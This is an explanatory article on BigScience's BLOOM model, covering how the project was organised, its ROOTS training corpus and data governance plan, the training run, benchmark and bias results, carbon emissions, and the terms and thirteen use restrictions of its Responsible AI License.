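# BLOOM: BigScience's open multilingual language model and its Responsible AI License

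## How BigScience organised the work and built BLOOM

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that generates text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, a research collaboration of mostly unpaid volunteers, trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. Anyone who accepted the licence could download, run and change the model, but the licence forbids thirteen kinds of use. People still disagree about whether a model released on these terms counts as open and whether the terms restrain anybody.

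### Language models, and who could get one in 2022

A language model estimates how probable a text is. It treats the text as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a single character or byte. At every position it computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the tokens before it. In the project's main paper, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a text of T tokens as the product of these steps:

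p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A model that can do this can also write: a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

*Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the announcement by the French national research organisation CNRS, explains training in plain terms. The model predicts the next word of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers from which the model computes its predictions. The final values of the parameters are the model's weights. Developers call the long first stage on general text pretraining, and any shorter training afterwards on narrower material fine-tuning. Because weights are files, anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without its maker, and the maker cannot take the copy back.

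In 2022 few people outside large companies had such copies. Zhang, Roller and colleagues wrote in *OPT* (May 2022) that the public could sometimes use large models through paid interfaces, but only a few well-funded laboratories had full access. They worked at Meta, which released its OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters but gave the largest, with 175 billion, only to researchers who asked for it. The earlier exceptions they listed included models of up to 20 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a research collective. They also listed some of Meta's earlier models, which had up to 13 billion parameters in the ordinary design and up to 1.1 trillion in a "sparse" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token.

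In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted model releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from closed to open. DeepMind kept its Gopher model entirely in-house. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, in four sizes over nine months. Users of the image generator Midjourney could type requests into a service run on the company's machines, and programmers could query GPT-3 from their own software through an interface (an API). In a "downloadable" release, developers publish the weights but withhold other components, such as the training data. In a "fully open" release, they publish every component, and Solaiman put BLOOM in this category. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be more closed.

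The trade-off Solaiman describes applies to BigScience's later decisions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off, but it can do neither once the weights are released. Closed release, however, makes a model hard for outsiders to audit and leaves a few rich firms in charge of the technology. Le Scao and colleagues also complain that developers trained most large models primarily on English because most researchers had no part in building them.

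### From a computing grant to a collaboration

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to late 2020 and early 2021, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, discussed the Jean Zay supercomputer with Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are the French public bodies that own and operate Jean Zay, which has close to 2,700 graphics processors (GPUs). The three soon decided to train a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models could hurt most. The grant application named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. The resulting grant of computing time was worth an estimated €3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's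 Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022).

Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers founded BigScience, which opened to everyone with a launch event in May 2021. More than 1,200 people registered, which gave them access to the project's communication channels. Akiki and colleagues could identify only 365 people who contributed directly to a released product. The usual figure of 38 countries is based on where 308 traced contributors lived, whereas Hugging Face reported more than 70 countries in its announcement. The largest group came from the United States.

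Ten initial proposals for working groups grew into 30 groups, each with its own chairs, on topics from tokenisation to carbon footprint. Some, such as the groups on biomedical and historical texts, worked largely independently of BLOOM. The organisers encouraged this because they wanted the project to benefit participants' own research.

BigScience made decisions by consensus. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), who were among the organisers, explain that this did not mean unanimity. Participants kept talking until they had dealt with every major objection, though in a few cases they gave up and asked another core organiser to decide. Most discussion was in writing, on Slack and in document comments, so that people in distant time zones could take part, but live meetings worked better for anything subtle.

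The common reference for these discussions was an ethical charter, which participants drafted over months of biweekly meetings. Its five core values are inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The organisers found utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics a poor fit because each works towards a single definition of value. Instead, they borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, which allows conflicting values to coexist. Members had the right to object to any value they disagreed with. Getting busy people to engage was hard, and the organisers adopted the final version by questionnaire, which lost some nuance.

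The participants who later wrote the licence, the model's documentation and the data rules worked from the charter. In it, BigScience promised to release the model "on an open basis, taking into account the risks" of its use. The promise covered both openness and responsibility, but BigScience did not rank them until it wrote the licence.

Akiki and colleagues acknowledge problems with how BigScience was organised. It never became a legal entity, which let people in industry join without formal approval from their managers but deterred companies with cautious legal departments. It also meant that the project could not pay anyone and had no money for expenses such as data licences. The schedule was another problem. Rules for handling data should come before the search for sources, which should come before cleaning and analysis. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so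 the groups did as much as they could in parallel, "with more or less success".

BigScience also depended on Hugging Face. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, the company often solved the problem with its own resources, and two of its employees ran the programme, one of them full time. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked there, think it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded otherwise. Because BigScience relied on a company and a state-owned computer, it is weaker evidence than it may look for what volunteers can do by themselves.

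A closing survey of participants is harder to interpret because only 24 people answered, about 2% of those registered, and presumably not the ones who had stopped taking part. Respondents rated communication within groups highly and communication between groups a good deal lower. Late joiners struggled to get oriented, some people disliked the dominance of English, and most wanted a bit more steering and more funding. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up.

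### ROOTS, the training text

BigScience's training corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.61 terabytes of text in 498 datasets. The project departed most clearly from normal practice in how it assembled this corpus. Developers usually start with a huge web crawl and filter it automatically, whereas BigScience tried to have people who knew each language choose the sources.

The organisers first chose the languages, starting with eight of the world's most widely spoken and recruiting fluent speakers of them. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its processing. This rule guarded against a known failure, in which software sorts web pages by language and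 nobody on the team can tell that the result is rubbish. It also made coverage depend on who took part. The charter had set an immediate goal of covering the world's twenty most spoken languages, but ROOTS contains no Russian, Japanese or German.

Participants next gathered sources, largely at hackathons with regional groups such as Machine Learning Tokyo, LatinX in AI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. They catalogued 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range, and the data team took the pages of those sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Computer code came from GitHub, but a bug in the processing pipeline limited it to files under GPL licences, a family of open-source licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms.

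*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) reports that all this made up 62% of the corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of text from a February 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl. According to the paper, the project used OSCAR because other large models relied on web crawls, so leaving crawled text out would have spoiled comparisons with them, and because the project was otherwise about a third short of the text that its computing budget called for. The 62% also includes bulk web text, since a good part of the Chinese data comes from WuDao, another web-based corpus.

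Filtering was meant to keep text "written by humans for humans" and to drop spam, advertising pages and stray code. For each OSCAR document the software measured such things as

- how often characters or words repeat,
- the share of special characters,
- the share of function words (like "the" and "of" in English), which is low in pages stuffed with search keywords,
- the share of words typical of pornographic spam, and
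- how badly a language model predicts the text, a sign that it may not be natural language.

Native speakers set the threshold for each measure in their own language, using a tool that showed what it would remove. Speakers did this for only 13 languages, so the team included OSCAR text in those languages only. The filters removed 17.2% of the English documents, 5.2% of the Basque and 48.8% of the Bengali, which suggests that a single threshold for all languages would have worked poorly. The team then searched for duplicates and found that long repeated passages made up about a fifth of the OSCAR data.

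Removing personal data caused one of the livelier disputes. The project used search patterns to find email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses and long identifying numbers, such as phone and credit card numbers. A pattern loose enough to catch most phone numbers also deletes dates and harmless figures that a model should learn from. Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, write that the argument over which categories to redact tested the consensus process before participants agreed on a final list. They applied the redaction only to OSCAR, which they judged the riskiest source. Laurençon and colleagues concede that it was "far from exhaustive" even in OSCAR.

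The sizes that Le Scao and colleagues list for each language give these shares of the finished corpus:

| Part of ROOTS | Size (GB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485.0 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.8% |
| Programming languages | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| 19 other natural languages | 155.9 | 9.7% |
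| 21 Niger-Congo languages | 0.43 | 0.03% |

English makes up a smaller share of BLOOM's training text than it did for most large models of the time. The bottom row of the table shows the Niger-Congo family, which accounts for nearly half of BLOOM's 46 languages but only about one part in 3,700 of the text. Swahili alone is more than half of that. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a novella. CNRS advertised a model covering twenty African languages, but that count included languages barely present in its training text. The shortage was partly outside BigScience's control, because its method needed text that was already digitised. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that such material over-represents privileged voices and language varieties.

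### The plan for governing the data

Much of the text in ROOTS is owned by someone or is about someone, and BigScience's data governance group wanted those people to keep a say in how it was used. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out the group's design. Providers, such as newspapers or archives, would pass text to data hosts, which would be organisations in the same region and ideally under the same law. Hosts would store the text and give model developers access to it under contract. A central Data Stewardship Organization would bring all parties together, with support from lawyers and advocacy groups, and supply template contracts to those who could not write their own.

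Under the design, each party would have to pass on the restrictions it had received, along with any of its own, so a newspaper's "research only" condition would still bind a developer two steps away. A host would also have to delete text when a person with a valid claim asked. To keep deleted text from surviving in other copies, developers would be barred from sharing the data and might have to fetch a fresh version at set intervals. This rules out free downloads of the corpus. Jernite, Pai and colleagues accepted this and argued that research can be inclusive and reproducible without open data. If researchers use only text that anyone may copy, they exclude communities that want to take part without giving up control.

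BigScience did not manage to set up the full international body before training began. Le Scao and colleagues describe three measures it took instead. It asked some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large corpus of scientific papers. It kept the sources separate until late in the processing, so that people could trace a text to its origin. Of the 498 datasets, it released the 223 that it judged it could redistribute, given their licences, privacy risks and agreements with custodians. Researchers who needed the rest could apply through a form.

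So outsiders could freely inspect fewer than half of the datasets behind a model that its makers presented as completely transparent. That is defensible on BigScience's own principles, though the plan was awkwardly lopsided. It would have let writers withdraw a text from a host's collection, but it could not remove what the model had already learned from that text, and by then anyone could copy the weights.

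### The model and the training run

BLOOM is a Transformer, the standard kind of neural network for language, in which each position in a text draws information from other positions through attention. It is "decoder-only", meaning that each position can draw only on earlier ones, as next-token prediction requires. It has 70 layers and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The modelling groups had compared several designs on smaller models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and this design did best on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Le Scao and colleagues warn that findings at 1.3 billion parameters may not hold at BLOOM's 176 billion.

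Attention alone ignores word order, so a Transformer needs some way to represent position. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Each layer has 112 parallel attention heads. For head i, the penalty is 2^(−8i/112) per token of distance, so some heads attend mostly to nearby words while others also attend to distant ones. In the team's trials, ALiBi gave smoother training and better results than the two alternatives.

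BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 items, which is large because it covers many languages. OPT and GPT-3 used a vocabulary fitted to English, which tends to split words in other languages into many pieces. The team wanted BLOOM to produce at most 10% more pieces per word than a vocabulary made for a single language. BLOOM met that target in five of the six languages the team checked. The exception was Arabic, where it produced 1.34 pieces per word, against 1.16 for the Arabic-only vocabulary.

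In an earlier trial with 104 billion parameters, training diverged, which means that the model's errors grew and did not recover. Le Scao and colleagues suspect the cause was float16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent anything above about 65,000. Intermediate results in a large network can overflow that limit. For the final run the team had newer processors, Nvidia's A100s, which support bfloat16, another 16-bit format that uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision. With bfloat16, and 32-bit arithmetic for the most sensitive steps, the instability went away. As a further precaution the team kept an extra normalisation layer, although the layer had slightly hurt performance in its tests. The team later acknowledged that bfloat16 may have made the layer unnecessary.

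The final run lasted from 11 March to 6 July 2022 on 384 A100 processors, with 32 more in reserve. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up some 350 gigabytes, and each processor had 80, so the software split the model both between layers and within them. It also ran several copies on different slices of the data. One or two processors failed in a typical week. Spare machines took over automatically, and the team saved the model's state every three hours, so failures erased little work. Meta's team, by comparison, had needed at least 35 manual restarts to train OPT-175B. BLOOM processed 366 billion tokens. ROOTS holds about 341 billion, and the team repeated some text for the last 25 billion after research that appeared during the run indicated that large models benefit from more data than developers had assumed.

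BigScience also trained five smaller versions of BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. It then made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM further on many tasks phrased as instructions.

### What BigScience made public

The training run was unusually public. The team live-tweeted it, as InfoQ's *BigScience Releases 176B Parameter AI Language Model BLOOM* (2022) noted, and published a chronicle of every fault. With the final weights, it released checkpoints (copies of the model from earlier in training) and the optimiser states needed to resume training from them. It also published its data-cleaning tools and a catalogue of the sources in ROOTS. It released the source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use, and the weights under BigScience's own licence, which has thirteen restrictions.

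Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face and is listed as a BLOOM contributor, could still call BLOOM "fully open" because that category requires only basic access to a system's components and documentation of them. BLOOM does not meet a stricter standard for its data, since 275 of the 498 datasets were available only through an application form, and arguably does not meet one for its weights either.

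## BLOOM's test results, carbon footprint and documentation

A language model's answer depends a good deal on the wording of the request, or prompt, so a developer can try many wordings and report whichever works best. Le Scao and colleagues wanted the scores a new user could expect, so they did not tune their prompts on a model. Participants wrote several prompts for each task before BLOOM's release and reviewed each other's for clarity. The team then ran each prompt with no worked example ("zero-shot") or with one ("one-shot"). Far better models exist now, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of how BLOOM performed with the languages and size BigScience chose.

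### English, translation and code

For English, the team used seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning problems such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given no examples, BLOOM generally scored below OPT-175B, Meta's model of almost the same size. Given one example, it matched or beat OPT-175B. Le Scao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on many languages did not hold BLOOM back in English. That seems too strong, because both models' average scores across prompts were near chance on most of the tasks, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. Le Scao and colleagues also reproduce results from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that gave each model five examples per task, all in English. BLOOM scored about the same as the first GPT-3 on HELM, and below OPT and newer models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

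BLOOM did better at translation. The usual score, BLEU, measures how much a machine's wording overlaps with a human translator's, on a scale of 0 to 100. On a standard English-to-French test, BLOOM with one of the better prompts scored 22.0 when given no example translation and 34.2 when given one. M2M-100, a dedicated translation system, scored 43.8. BLOOM often answered in the wrong language or kept writing after it had finished the sentence. Cutting off the surplus text raised its English-to-French score on a set of informal dialogues from 5.7 to 37.6.

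A second translation test, Flores-101, covered many more languages. These are one-shot scores on spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that divides text into pieces in the same way for every language:

| Direction | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
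| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba to Swahili | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The M2M-100 model in this comparison had 615 million parameters, nearly 300 times fewer than BLOOM, which makes BLOOM's leads less impressive. But BLOOM also translated well from Galician, which is not among its training languages, though it is close to Portuguese.

Le Scao and colleagues attribute BLOOM's near-total failure to translate between Swahili and Yoruba to a lack of training text, saying each language had under 50,000 tokens. But their own table lists 236 megabytes of Swahili and 90 of Yoruba, which is roughly 50 million and 19 million tokens at the corpus average of about 4.7 bytes per token. The paper's figure is hundreds of times too low, perhaps because someone wrote thousands for millions. The explanation also doesn't fit Swahili, which BLOOM translated into English well.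 BLOOM's weak language was Yoruba, which also came last of 17 languages in an experiment where the team trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical features, such as singular and plural, from BLOOM's internal representations of sentences. Yoruba scored 0.36, against 0.43 for random guessing.

In the HumanEval test, a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on the first try, while Codex-12B, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on code, solved 28.8%. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX solved 15.4%, almost the same as BLOOM, with about a ninth of the parameters.

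### What BLOOMZ added

BLOOM had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, which probably accounts for many of its low zero-shot scores. To address this, BigScience participants assembled xP3, a collection of prompts for 83 existing datasets covering 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, and fine-tuned BLOOM on it to produce BLOOMZ. The prompts are in English even where the data is not, though the team also made a version of xP3 with machine-translated prompts. Fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, less than 4% of what BLOOM had processed in pretraining, and the team saw little further gain after the first 1 to 6 billion.

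The team tested BLOOMZ on types of task that it had left out of the fine-tuning. Given no examples, BLOOM had scored near chance on these tasks in several languages, while BLOOMZ scored well above chance. BLOOMZ did worse than BLOOM on coding, however, solving 12.1% of the HumanEval problems on the first try. Le Scao and colleagues suspect that xP3 contained too little plain code-writing. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) lists BLOOMZ models in all six of BLOOM's sizes and a second family, mT0, that BigScience also fine-tuned on xP3.

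### The stereotype test

The team tested BLOOM for bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs in which one sentence states a stereotype ("Women can't drive") and the other names a different group. They prompted BLOOM to pick the sentence that was more likely or realistic. A model with no preference would score 50%, and BLOOM scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French. Le Scao and colleagues write that this "suggests an overall absence of bias".

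The detailed results are less reassuring, with scores differing significantly from 50% in five of the ten categories in English and seven in French. Most of the differences were small, but religion reached 53.8% in English and 53.0% in French. An average near 50% can also result from opposite preferences cancelling out. BLOOM also performed near chance on many zero-shot prompts, and a model that cannot follow the question will score near 50% however biased it is. The team tested two of BLOOM's 46 languages and acknowledges that little material existed for testing the others.

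### Why BLOOM aged quickly

BLOOM was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had 366 billion tokens for 176 billion parameters, or about 2 per parameter.

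By a common approximation, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 3.9 × 10²³ for BLOOM. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters, a third of BLOOM's size, on 1.1 trillion tokens, more than three times the text in ROOTS. The study came too late for BigScience to change its plans, and the extra 25 billion tokens raised the ratio only from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter.

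Within a year, Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) described models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, each trained on at least a trillion tokens. Some ran on a single GPU, whereas BLOOM's weights alone filled several of the largest GPUs available. BLOOM was unlikely to keep many users because it was both weaker and more expensive to run.

### Emissions

BigScience accounted for BLOOM's emissions more fully than any developer had done for a large language model before. The main study is Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, by three contributors to the project. The final run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on chips rated at 400 watts, or about 433 megawatt-hours (MWh). France's largely nuclear grid emitted about 57 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide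 with the same warming effect. So the electricity comes to

433,196 kWh × 0.057 kg per kWh ≈ 24.7 tonnes.

The rated power is an upper limit. Luccioni and colleagues also measured the extra power the machines drew while training BLOOM. It averaged about 109 kilowatts, or only about 310 MWh over 118 days.

Most earlier estimates counted only the electricity used for computing. Luccioni and colleagues added 11.2 tonnes for BLOOM's share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers and GPUs, spread over a six-year working life. They also added what they call idle consumption, the power used for cooling, networks, storage and servers that are on but not computing. They measured this at 91 kilowatts, which adds 14.6 tonnes and brings the total to 50.5 tonnes.

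Le Scao and colleagues give a total of 81 tonnes because they put emissions from idle consumption at 45 tonnes. The lower figure is more credible. At 57 grams per kWh, 45 tonnes would require about 790 MWh, a constant draw of some 280 kilowatts, but that whole section of the supercomputer drew only 200 kilowatts while training BLOOM.

The final training run produced only 37% of the project's electricity-related emissions. Trials and other work brought the total to 66 tonnes, including 15 tonnes for the 104-billion-parameter model whose training had diverged. Luccioni and colleagues estimate that the whole project emitted about 124 tonnes, including emissions from equipment manufacturing and idle power.

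Their comparison with other models counts only electricity:

| Model | Energy (MWh) | Grid (g CO₂eq per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 433 | 57 | 25 |
| OPT-175B | 324 | 231 | 70 |
| Gopher | 1,066 | 330 | 352 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 429 | 502 |

Luccioni and colleagues inferred several of these numbers from other developers' papers. Zhang and colleagues had reported 75 tonnes for OPT, which implies 324 MWh on a grid emitting 231 grams per kilowatt-hour. The 70 tonnes in the table does not quite match the reported figure. The totals for GPT-3 and Gopher appear to be the published figures of 552 and 380 tonnes divided by their data centres' overhead factors.

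BLOOM's emissions were low because of where it was trained, even though it used a third more energy than OPT. *LLaMA* compared models as if all had been trained on the average US grid, at 385 grams per kWh. At that rate, BLOOM's electricity would have produced about 167 tonnes and OPT's 125.

Running BLOOM also produces emissions. Luccioni and colleagues tracked a public copy on Google's servers for 18 days, during which it handled 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, about 4 watt-hours per request. About three-quarters of that energy went into keeping the model loaded in memory. At 19 kilograms of CO₂-equivalent a day, this copy would have taken about three and a half years to match the emissions from the electricity used in the final training run.

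The published details about BLOOM make it useful for checking emissions estimates. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated emissions for many models, often from sparse information. Its figure for BLOOM was 220 tonnes because its method assumed a different location and electricity supply from those actually used. Nobody could have spotted an error of that size for a model whose developer disclosed nothing.

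### The model card and outside ratings

BigScience's main document for users was a model card, which gives BLOOM's technical specifications, training details, intended uses, unsuitable uses and known limits. Participants from several working groups wrote it together, mostly in live sessions, and made similar cards for the checkpoints. The licence's thirteen restrictions draw on the card's account of intended uses and limits.

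In June 2023, Stanford researchers Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues checked ten developers against the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act (*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, 2023). They picked twelve requirements that they could judge from public information, covering data, computing, the model and its deployment. Two of the researchers independently scored every developer from 0 to 4 on each requirement. BLOOM came first with 36 points out of 48. Tech Brew (2023) listed 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for LLaMA, and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported 7 for Anthropic. Bommasani is one of BLOOM's many contributors, though the team published a justification for every grade.

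The ranking partly reflects the choice of requirements, most of which concern disclosure. Open releases did well on data and computing, while closed ones, whose makers can monitor use, did better on deployment. PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12 points there.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) shows the same unevenness in more detail. It rated BLOOMZ and nine other models by the share of criteria that the developer met in each area:

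| Area | BLOOMZ | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 100% | 48% |
| Access to the model | 100% | 57% |
| Labour | 86% | 17% |
| Data | 60% | 20% |
| Usage policy | 20% | 44% |
| Computing | 14% | 17% |
| Risks | 0% | 24% |
| Mitigations | 0% | 26% |

The 14% for computing is odd for a project that measured its electricity use so carefully, but the index rated BLOOMZ, and most of the published measurements concern BLOOM. The zeros for risks and mitigations are harder to explain. BigScience had described in great detail how it made the model, but had said much less about the model's risks and what it had done to reduce them.

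Disclosure across the industry has not improved much since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes as setting a higher standard for useful disclosure. Releasing open weights is no longer a good sign of how transparent a developer is in other ways. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies in the index disclose little or nothing about their environmental impact.

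### Later public models

BigScience's approach to documentation continued mainly in public and non-profit projects. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with their training data, and *OLMo* (2024) reports that pretraining two versions with 7 billion parameters used 239 MWh and emitted about 70 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That exceeds the emissions from BLOOM's electricity use, although OLMo used only a little over half as much energy. The difference is largely because one OLMo run took place in Australia, where the grid emitted 610 grams per kWh.

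*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) examines training on Jean Zay, the machine that trained BLOOM, and includes emissions sources that Luccioni and colleagues left out, such as leaking refrigerant and diesel for emergency generators. Its manufacturing data is also better, because Nvidia now publishes a carbon footprint for its H100 chips (164 kilograms each), while the BLOOM study had to use an outside estimate of 150 kilograms for the older A100.

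BLOOM's closest successor is Apertus, a multilingual model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Like BLOOM, the model was trained on a public supercomputer, but its makers corrected BLOOM's worst imbalance, which was between training data and model size. They used 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter for the larger model.

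The Apertus team also handled languages and data differently. Its training text includes more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Coverage on that scale has to rely on automatic sorting of web text, which BigScience had tried to avoid. Instead of negotiating permissions, the Apertus team used openly available text and left out websites that had since opted out of AI crawling, even if it had an older copy. This approach requires less of a developer than BigScience's plan for data hosts and contracts, and it has the advantage of being feasible for trillions of tokens.

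Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss consortium released its weights, data and training code. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026 came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

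## What the BLOOM licence allows and forbids, and whether it is open source

BigScience wanted researchers everywhere to have BLOOM, but it did not want to approve every use of the model. It first considered releasing the weights under a non-commercial licence. According to Jernite and colleagues, the participants dropped this idea because commercial use was hard to define, and whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other facts about it. For example, a charity's free chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, while a company may charge for something as low-risk as translating menus. BigScience therefore allowed commercial use and listed uses that it forbade to everyone.

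### The proposal behind the licence

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, had already proposed that developers put use restrictions in their licences. A licence is a contract in which the owner of intellectual property, such as a copyright or a patent, permits someone else to use it on certain conditions. A use restriction is a condition that forbids a kind of use, such as surveillance, whoever the user is and whether or not they pay. Contractor and colleagues wanted a middle course between releasing a model with no conditions and keeping it on the developer's own servers. There were many ethical guidelines for AI, but they weren't binding, and legislation was slow.

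Contractor and colleagues showed that developers could derive restrictions from documents they already had. Ethical guidelines could be the basis for clauses against wrongful uses, such as imitating someone's voice to damage their reputation. Technical documentation could be the basis for clauses against uses that a model is bad at. For instance, IBM's weather forecaster was trained on data from the northeastern United States, so its licence could forbid forecasts for anywhere else. As an example of how not to write a restriction, Contractor and colleagues cited the licence for JSON, a common data format. It requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and most users can persuade themselves that they comply.

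Several of these researchers belonged to the RAIL Initiative, which has promoted use restrictions since 2019 and helped BigScience write its licence. The group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a licence that contains use restrictions and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same ones.

### The terms, paragraph by paragraph

BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May, while BLOOM was still training. The licence covers the weights, checkpoints and optimiser states, but grants no rights to the training data. The source code is licensed separately under Apache 2.0.

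Paragraphs 2 and 3 of the licence grant broad rights and resemble Apache 2.0. Anyone may copy, adapt, publish and share BLOOM worldwide for free, and this permission is perpetual and irrevocable as long as they keep to the terms. They may also use any patents that the contributors hold on the model for free, but a user who sues somebody claiming that BLOOM infringes their patent loses that patent permission.

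Paragraph 4 requires anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative to include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the recipient. They must also notify later users of these restrictions, provide a copy of the licence, mark any files they changed and keep the copyright notices. Otherwise they may set their own terms, including a price. Sharing includes running the model for other people over the internet, so a company that does this must pass on the restrictions even if its customers never receive the weights.

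Paragraph 5 bans the uses listed in an attachment. Users must also require their own users to comply.

Under paragraph 6, BigScience claims no rights in the text a user generates, "except as set forth herein". The user is accountable for that text and how it is later used, and no use of it may breach the licence, whether at the time it is generated or afterwards.

In paragraph 7, BigScience reserves the right to restrict use that breaches the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. But it has no connection to the machines that run other people's copies. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, BigScience had in mind emergencies in which a serious fault might require everyone to switch to a corrected model. Some users objected that the wording could force them to adopt every new version, even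 a worse one.

The rest of the licence is mostly standard. It disclaims warranties and contributors' liability, and it keeps the other terms in force if a court strikes one out. It has no procedure for breaches. BigScience dropped the terms in Contractor and colleagues' model licence that let the licensor end the agreement, demand every copy back and announce the violation on a website for a year.

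The licence defines a derivative broadly. The definition covers modified and fine-tuned versions of BLOOM, and also any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, internal activations or outputs. It explicitly includes training a new model on text that BLOOM generated. The thirteen restrictions apply to such a model even if it has a different design and contains none of BLOOM's weights.

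### The thirteen restrictions

The attachment lists the restrictions without grouping them. They fall roughly into five kinds:

| Kind | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Illegality | Breaking any applicable law |
| Harm to people | Exploiting or harming minors; spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others; spreading personal information that someone could use to harm an individual; defaming, disparaging or harassing others; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort a member's behaviour harmfully |
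| Deception about the author | Generating or spreading text in any context without stating that a machine wrote it; impersonating others |
| Discrimination | Discriminating against or harming people on the basis of their social behaviour or personality; discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics |
| High-stakes decisions | Fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights or create binding obligations; medical advice and interpretation of medical results; information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes |

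Some of these bans, such as the one on false information, depend on the user's purpose. The bans on discrimination also cover uses that discriminate unintentionally. The bans on medical advice and undisclosed machine-generated text apply even if no one could be harmed, so they are the easiest to breach by accident.

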